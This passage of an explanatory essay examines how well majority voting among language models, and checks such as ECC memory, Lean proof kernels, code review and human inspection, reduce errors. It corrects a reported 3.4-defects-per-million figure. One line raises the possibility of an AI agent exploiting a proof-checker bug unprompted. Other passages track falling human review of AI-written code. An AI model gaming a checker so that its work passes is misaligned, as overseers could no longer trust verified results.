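Patel and colleagues describe a system that also splits tasks into small actions and votes on each one. It uses models from different companies and groups their answers by meaning, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. It starts with five votes and adds more, up to 13, if they are divided. The researchers report 3.4 defects per million actions across three kinds of office work (financial documents, customer support and contracts), starting from models with a 5% error rate.

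The paper doesn't state how many actions were tested, though showing such a rate would take about 881,000 actions without a failure. Its appendix says the figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which is the majority formula above. The 3.4 was therefore calculated from the 5% error rate, assuming errors are independent, and is not a count of defects.

The calculation is also slightly wrong, although 13 is indeed the smallest odd number of votes that meets the target. Thirteen independent votes, each with a 5% error rate, give 1.0 defects per million, and eleven give 5.8.

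A more serious problem is that the errors aren't independent, by Patel and colleagues' own measurement. They put the correlation between the errors of different companies' models at about 0.08, on a scale where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation ρ:

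P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each have a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. A correlation of 0.08 between their errors raises that to 0.63%. The difference is modest for a pair but matters far more for a large group, because 13 independent models almost never make seven errors at once.

Patel and colleagues' formula for larger groups assumes that in a share ρ of actions all the models succeed or fail together, and that in the rest they err independently:

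defect rate = (1 − ρ) × (rate with independent errors) + ρ × *p*

The second term doesn't depend on the number of votes. With a correlation of 0.08 and an error rate of 5%, it is 0.4%, or 4,000 per million.

| Votes per action | Defects per million actions, as reported | Formula, independent errors | Formula, correlation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,160 | 5,070 |
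| 9 | 80 | 33 | 4,030 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4,000 |

Going from one vote to five cuts defects by a factor of ten, and going from five to thirteen cuts the remaining defects by about a fifth. By this formula, the finished system would have more than a thousand times the defects that Patel and colleagues report. It would still have one-twelfth the defects of a single cheap model and 40% of the defects of the single stronger model in their comparison, which had a 1% error rate.

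They conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, but they made a mistake in rearranging the formula. Their version gives the share of actions on which errors must be independent, not the share on which they may coincide. Solved correctly for 13 votes, the formula gives a tolerable correlation of about 0.00005, which means the models' outcomes could be linked on no more than about one action in 20,000.

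The formula describes only one way errors can be correlated. If some actions are harder than others, and the error rate varies smoothly between them with the same average and the same correlation, 13 votes give about 1,900 defects per million. The system's true rate is unknown, but neither pattern gives a rate near 3.4 per million. The correlation of 0.08 may also be too low. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their written answers.

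The rule for adding votes also limits how low the defect rate can go. In the published procedure, an answer wins as soon as it has 60% of the votes, so three of the first five are enough. If three of those five models make the same mistake, the system never queries the other eight, and its defect rate can't fall below that of five votes. Elsewhere, Patel and colleagues describe a 3–2 split as a reason to ask for more votes. Even if the system accepted the first five votes only when they split 4–1 or 5–0, independent errors would produce four or more wrong votes about 30 times per million.

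Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share. They report finding shared errors only where a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had. Such tasks are common in contract work.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Separately written versions of a program can also share mistakes, as in Butler and Finelli's example of three versions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had measured how often this happens in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

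The programs were good, each failing on about 700 of the million inputs on average, and six never failed. If their errors had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult, though they had not copied from each other. Some, for example, had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the computer rounds numbers.

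Even so, a majority vote among three programs picked at random would have failed on about 37 inputs per million, 19 times fewer than a single program. If the programs' errors had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one per million. Voting can therefore still be useful, but it may reduce errors much less than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

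Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

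Some models were near copies of each other. Two from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer when both missed a question, even when they came from different companies. Voting is therefore less likely to remove the errors they still make, though they don't necessarily fail together more often, because they make fewer errors in total.

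Combining models from different suppliers seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by two to seven percentage points. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports no such difference among a smaller group of models, with 42.0% agreement on errors for pairs that shared the same original training and 43.9% for pairs that didn't. Gorbett and colleagues measured models' judgments from both their internal activity and their written answers. With one way of reading that activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly. Each model's own error rate mattered as much as the correlation, so a buyer gains little by adding a different model that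 is also worse.

Choosing models by how differently they actually behave works somewhat better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), majority votes among five models chosen this way gave 0.84 more right answers and 1.26 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than votes among equally capable models. This improvement is far smaller than the tenfold cuts in errors that the majority formula predicts.

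*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit on how much voting can reduce errors when the models' errors partly depend on a common factor, such as how misleading a question is. Adding voters averages out the independent part of these errors but not the common part. If each model errs 5% of the time and the common factor accounts for half of the variation, no number of votes can bring the error rate below 1%.

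The most common way to vote is to ask one model the same question repeatedly, and the share of errors common to all the votes can then be very large. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from the same model to the same difficult science question. For GPT-4.1, at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed in 77% of sets. In those sets the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time, and the lead rule would then have stopped almost immediately on the wrong answer. Current models would get more of these questions right, but a model's agreement with itself is still evidence of consistency, not accuracy.

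### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show how this affects a vote. They gave 15 models without web access 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%.

The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because when only one model misses a question, it counts as agreeing with itself. But the vote confirms that errors overlapped heavily. The fifteen models together chose a wrong answer on 15.7% of questions, compared with about 2% expected if models of the same average accuracy had made independent errors.

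Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true compared with the best model. But the 15 models averaged only 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them. For someone who didn't know which model was best, taking the vote would have been better than picking a model at random, but testing the models first, even on a modest set of questions, and using only the winner would have been better still.

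Combining unequal models has this drawback elsewhere too. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models from 21 suppliers. Chen tried all 455 possible groups of three from 15 of these models. On hard questions, the majority vote scored on average ten percentage points below the group's best member. Two weak models that agree outvote a strong one. Weighting votes by each model's past accuracy would reduce this effect, but measuring that accuracy requires the same test that would identify the best model.

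### When every model seems to be wrong

Chen also pointed out a strict limit on any method that returns one of the models' own answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question. Such a method is wrong whenever every model is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the models miss. Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine β, because two groups with the same error rates and correlations can differ in how often all their members fail at once. Finding β requires grading every model on the same questions and counting the ones they all miss.

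*CO · FAILURE* (2026), Chen's September correction, traced an apparent industry-wide blind spot to mistakes in the evaluation. In June Chen had reported that all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. Sixteen of the 17 cases were grading faults, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no response could match, and in the other an answer had been cut off. After the audit, every question had a correct answer from at least one model.

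Other apparent blind spots disappeared in the same way. The June study found that every model missed ten of 79 science questions when Chen removed the multiple-choice options, but most of those ten made no sense without the options. Of the 79 questions, 54 did make sense without them, and each of those was answered correctly by at least one model under the usual grading rule. On programming problems, the first grader had rejected correct outputs because it accepted only one form.

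A wrong answer key makes models appear to share an error, because they all fail the same question. This inflates any measured correlation between their errors, including the one in the Colombian test, where all 15 models missed the same five questions. One of those five depended on a document that the models did not have, and Manrique and colleagues classed another as ambiguous and a third as a matter of contested doctrine. When every model fails the same question, researchers should check the question first.

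Chen's limit still holds after the correction but is much less restrictive. After the audit, the best single model scored 98.8% on the mathematics questions, so even perfect selection among all 67 models could add only 1.2 percentage points. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* similarly identifies a level of single-agent performance above which more agents are unlikely to help, and it correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of the configurations used to check it.

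There was more to gain on Colombian law, where at least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, nearly eight percentage points more than the best single model. Counting votes could not recover those extra answers, because on many of these questions the models that were right were in the minority.

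## How checking makes an unreliable tool usable

Voting can't remove an error that all the models share, but a check that works in a different way from the tool, such as running a program or comparing a figure with its source, often can. How much it helps depends on how many errors it misses:

residual error rate = error rate × share of errors the check misses

The residual error rate is the error rate that remains after checking. If a tool is wrong on 5% of answers and a check catches 90% of the errors, the residual error rate is 0.5%, or 5,000 per million. To reach Six Sigma's 3.4 per million, the check would have to catch 99.993% of the errors, missing only about one in 15,000.

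The formula assumes that somebody corrects every error the check catches. If the user instead discards rejected answers and asks again until one passes, the result also depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose a tool solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, and right answers always pass. In 10,000 attempts, a check that catches 90% of wrong answers would pass 100 right answers and 990 wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If the check caught 99.9%, about 9% would be wrong. A very unreliable tool can therefore be useful, but only with a very strong check.

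### Error-correcting memory

Bits in a computer's memory occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or back. Most users of large servers never notice, because the memory stores extra bits for checking. A common scheme, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of mismatched check bits shows which one, and the hardware flips it back. If two bits flip, the hardware can detect the error but can't correct it.

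*Variable Read Disturbance* (2025), a study of bits that flip when a computer repeatedly reads neighbouring rows of memory, calculates how well SECDED works at the highest rate found in its experiments, five flipped bits in a row of 65,536. At that rate, about 5,500 in every million 72-bit blocks would contain a flipped bit, and SECDED could repair all but about 15 of them. Nearly all of those 15 would have exactly two flipped bits, which SECDED can detect but not repair. Three or more flips, which SECDED can wrongly treat as a single flip, would occur in about one in 38 million blocks.

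These figures assume that bit flips are independent, but a faulty chip can corrupt many bits in the same block. Some servers therefore use stronger "chipkill" codes, which can recover the data even if a whole chip fails.

Error-correcting memory protects only stored data, so it can't catch a result that was already wrong when the processor stored it. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) examined processors that had passed their factory tests but sometimes computed wrong results without reporting an error. The median rate among these faulty chips was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 51 days per chip.

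### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A fairly small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, so it doesn't matter how often the author makes mistakes.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. At 17 million lines of Lean, the proof was far too long for anyone to check by reading. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after confirming four things:

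- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separately written checkers accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and one independent checker went through the full proof in just under 28 minutes.

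The first and third checks are necessary because the kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the theorem the reader has in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the type for natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as well-formed. Nobody could prove it, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because an AI could prove it easily and the kernel would accept the proof.

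Xena also looked at the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who took the code as proof of the main result would have been wrong in about 13% of cases. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

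The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. Their objection matters to anyone who wants to learn the argument from the paper, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem if the formal statement is right.

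The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a missing check. An older copy of nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it too. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed, and compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either.

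*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, is less pessimistic. It reports that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in Lean and one in nanoda, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore have rejected the proof. De Moura's team fixed Lean's bug within an hour of the report. The case supports using independent checkers, although it is also another example of two separately written programs failing on the same input.

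A stronger remedy is a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Breitner built with Claude and which was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Con-leche's own proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), a second version in another programming language covers most of that remaining risk. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

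### Software tests and code review

Few tasks have a formal statement that a kernel can check. The next best way to check a program is to run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Such tests are easy to repeat but can miss rare failures. The student programs for intercepting missiles had all passed 200 tests, which is unsurprising, because a program that fails on 700 of every million inputs has only a 13% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests.

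In code review, another programmer reads each change before it goes into the product. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) collected measurements of the share of defects that such inspections find. The median was 30% and the mean 34%, but individual results ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%. At the median rate, a change with a 5% chance of containing a defect would still have a 3.5% chance after review.

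AI now writes code faster than people can review it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief had ordered staff to double output with AI. Changes per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them.

| Review of code changes at the company | Before | By April 2026 |
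|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated AI reviewer examined | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that undid earlier ones, called reverts, did not rise, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts are a coarse measure that misses many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

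The drop in human review might not have shown up in reverts anyway. If reviewers catch 30% of defects in the changes they read, reviewing 89% of changes removes 27% of all defects and reviewing 68% removes 20%. The number of defects that get through would rise by only about 9% per change, and the AI reviewers may have caught some of those. Doubling the number of changes has a much larger effect, because users would encounter about twice as many defects even if the defect rate per change stayed the same.

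The company may not be typical, since it didn't limit spending on AI tools, but human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for changes made with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without AI, so AI-written code isn't the only reason for the decline.

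### Human inspectors

Factories have measured the accuracy of their inspectors for a century. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the typical error rate in visual inspection at 20% to 30%, and the lowest at about one in 1,000, for very simple accept-or-reject decisions only. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they reject good items. If the typical figure is the share of defects they miss, they catch 70% to 80%. In recent studies of one widely used test, in which a liquid dye makes surface cracks visible, people detected only about half of the flaws.

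Inspectors' average accuracy depends heavily on the kind of defect. In See's preliminary results on inspecting rolled foil tabs, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) reports that people looking for 105 cracks in welds could easily see a shallow crack in thin metal but overlooked the same crack in thick metal. Irregular weld surfaces also camouflaged the smallest cracks.

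Repeated inspection helps less when inspectors tend to miss the same defects. If three inspectors each catch 75% of defects independently, together they miss only 1.6%. Suppose instead that half of the defects are easy, and each inspector catches 95% of those, while the other half are hard, and each catches 55%. Each inspector still catches 75% overall, but together they now miss 4.6%, nearly all of them hard defects.

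Repeated inspections can also be inconsistent. Torbeck (2010) describes a drug factory whose staff inspected every vial three times for lint and black specks. The second round found more rejects than the first, and some defects remained after the third. With the same standard and care, the second round should have found fewer, because the first had already removed some. Unless the increase was due to chance, the inspectors' standard or care changed between rounds.

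Comparing two inspectors' results also gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. Suppose one finds 60 defects in a batch, the other finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The first inspector found 40 of the second's 50, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. The first inspector's 60 defects are then about 80% of the total, so the batch had about 75. The two found 70 different defects between them, so about five remain. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) shows that an estimate is possible even without a record of which defects both inspectors found. The method assumes that the inspectors work independently. If both overlook the same hard defects, their lists overlap too much and the estimate of what remains is too low.

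### Rare errors and fluent text

AI errors could be harder to catch than scratches on a panel because they get rarer as the tools improve. See and colleagues report that human inspection becomes ineffective in factories with defect rates of one per million, where engineers instead watch the process for early signs of trouble, such as a shift in the mean. A language model has no measured dimension to watch in this way.

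Automation also changes the inspector's job from searching for defects to supervising a machine that searches for them. See and colleagues expect attention to lapse more in that passive role. If 0.5% of answers contain an error, a reviewer will find nothing wrong in 199 out of 200 on average, and so will get little practice at noticing errors.

The second is that wrong answers look like right ones. A misplaced weld often looks untidy, but a language model writes a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Megahed and colleagues, whose models read the recall notices, caution that an extracted record can be correctly formatted, with the right type of value in every field, and still be wrong. The reviewer has to go back to the source because the output doesn't show the error.

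A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by slipping known errors into their queue. If they catch 70 of 100, the rate is about 70%, give or take nine percentage points, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting errors also keeps reviewers from going a whole day without finding anything.

### Selective answering

Checking takes much less work if the tool can flag its doubtful answers. It can then withhold those answers or pass them to a person, and the user can accept the rest unchecked. Suppose a tool gets 5% of answers wrong, and the 20% it flags contain 80% of its errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and 40 of those are among the 200 flagged. The other 800 contain only ten errors, a rate of 1.25%.

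Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a check flags 200 answers that include 40 of the errors. Reviewers still have to go through the flagged answers. If they catch and correct 75% of the errors there, ten remain, along with the ten that the check missed, so 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 at the same detection rate would leave 12.5 errors on average but take five times as much work.

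*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) tested a system that selects images of a particle detector's silicon sensors for people to check. People needed to look at only 15% of the 5,030 images. The system missed twelve images that showed a defect, or 2.54% of all such images, which implies that about 470 images showed defects. That is about 9% of the whole set, compared with about 0.3% of the images that nobody looked at. The operators also add some normal images to those the inspector sees, because an inspector who saw only suspect images would tend to approve every flag.

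A language model's stated confidence is the obvious signal for choosing which of its answers to check. This works only if wrong answers get lower ratings than right ones, and the better calibration of recent models doesn't guarantee that. A model that gives 95% confidence to every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for choosing which answers to check.

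In the Princeton tests of 15 agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The next table shows what the agents' scores would mean for a tool that is wrong on 5% of answers and flags the 20% it is least sure of. It assumes the ratings for right and wrong answers follow two normal curves with the same spread.

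| Chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one | Share of errors among the flagged 20% | Error rate among the other 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ratings carry no information) | 20% | 5.0% |
| 54% (lowest of the 15 agents, and also the most accurate) | 24% | 4.8% |
| 75% (highest of the 15 agents) | 52% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.2% |

So catching 80% of errors by flagging 20% of answers, as in the example, would take much better ratings than any of these agents produced. Even with the best agent's ratings, 3% of the unflagged answers would be wrong. Other signals may work better than asking the model, such as disagreement between several votes, a failed test, or a value that doesn't appear in the source document. Voting can miss a shared mistake, though, because the votes will agree.

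### When checking costs as much as the work

Whether to check follows the same logic as Deming's inspection rule, except that the alternative is now to do the work oneself. A tool with a check saves effort when:

cost of the tool + cost of checking + error rate × cost of redoing the work < cost of doing the work by hand

Suppose a clerk takes 60 seconds to find a value in a document and type it in. A tool does this almost instantly but gets 5% of the values wrong. If the clerk can check each value in 15 seconds, the average time per value is 18 seconds, including 3 for corrections. If checking takes the full 60 seconds, the average is 63, and the clerk would be faster without the tool.

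The difference in effort between finding an answer and checking it varies widely. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and a computer can check the finished proof in under half an hour once it has compiled the code. Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power. To compile a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's writer had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic. In code review, the median inspection in the 2016 survey found 1.18 defects per hour of staff time, or one every 51 minutes. If a better tool halved the number of defects in the code, each one would take reviewers twice as long to find.

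The tool's design can make checking easier. An AI reviewer that attaches its comment to a particular line lets the programmer look at that line and judge the comment. A developer in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described working this way. In the same study, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments are valid, so the automated reviewer also creates work.

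Checking a tool's answer sometimes takes as much work as doing the task without the tool. A voter who gets a registration deadline from a chatbot can confirm it only by looking it up on the official website, which is what the voter would have done without the chatbot. Similarly, a reader who needs to be sure that a summary of a long case file leaves nothing out has to read the whole file. The chatbot and the summary can still help people who would otherwise not have looked at all.

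Sometimes the user can't check at all. If a tenant gets a letter in a language they can't read and has an AI translate it, they can't tell whether "must" should have been "may". Without a check, the residual error rate is the tool's full error rate. The translation may still be good enough for finding out what the letter is about, but not for deciding whether to sign it. Megahed and colleagues advise against automated extraction where errors could have serious consequences and nobody plans to review the results. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person approves its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.
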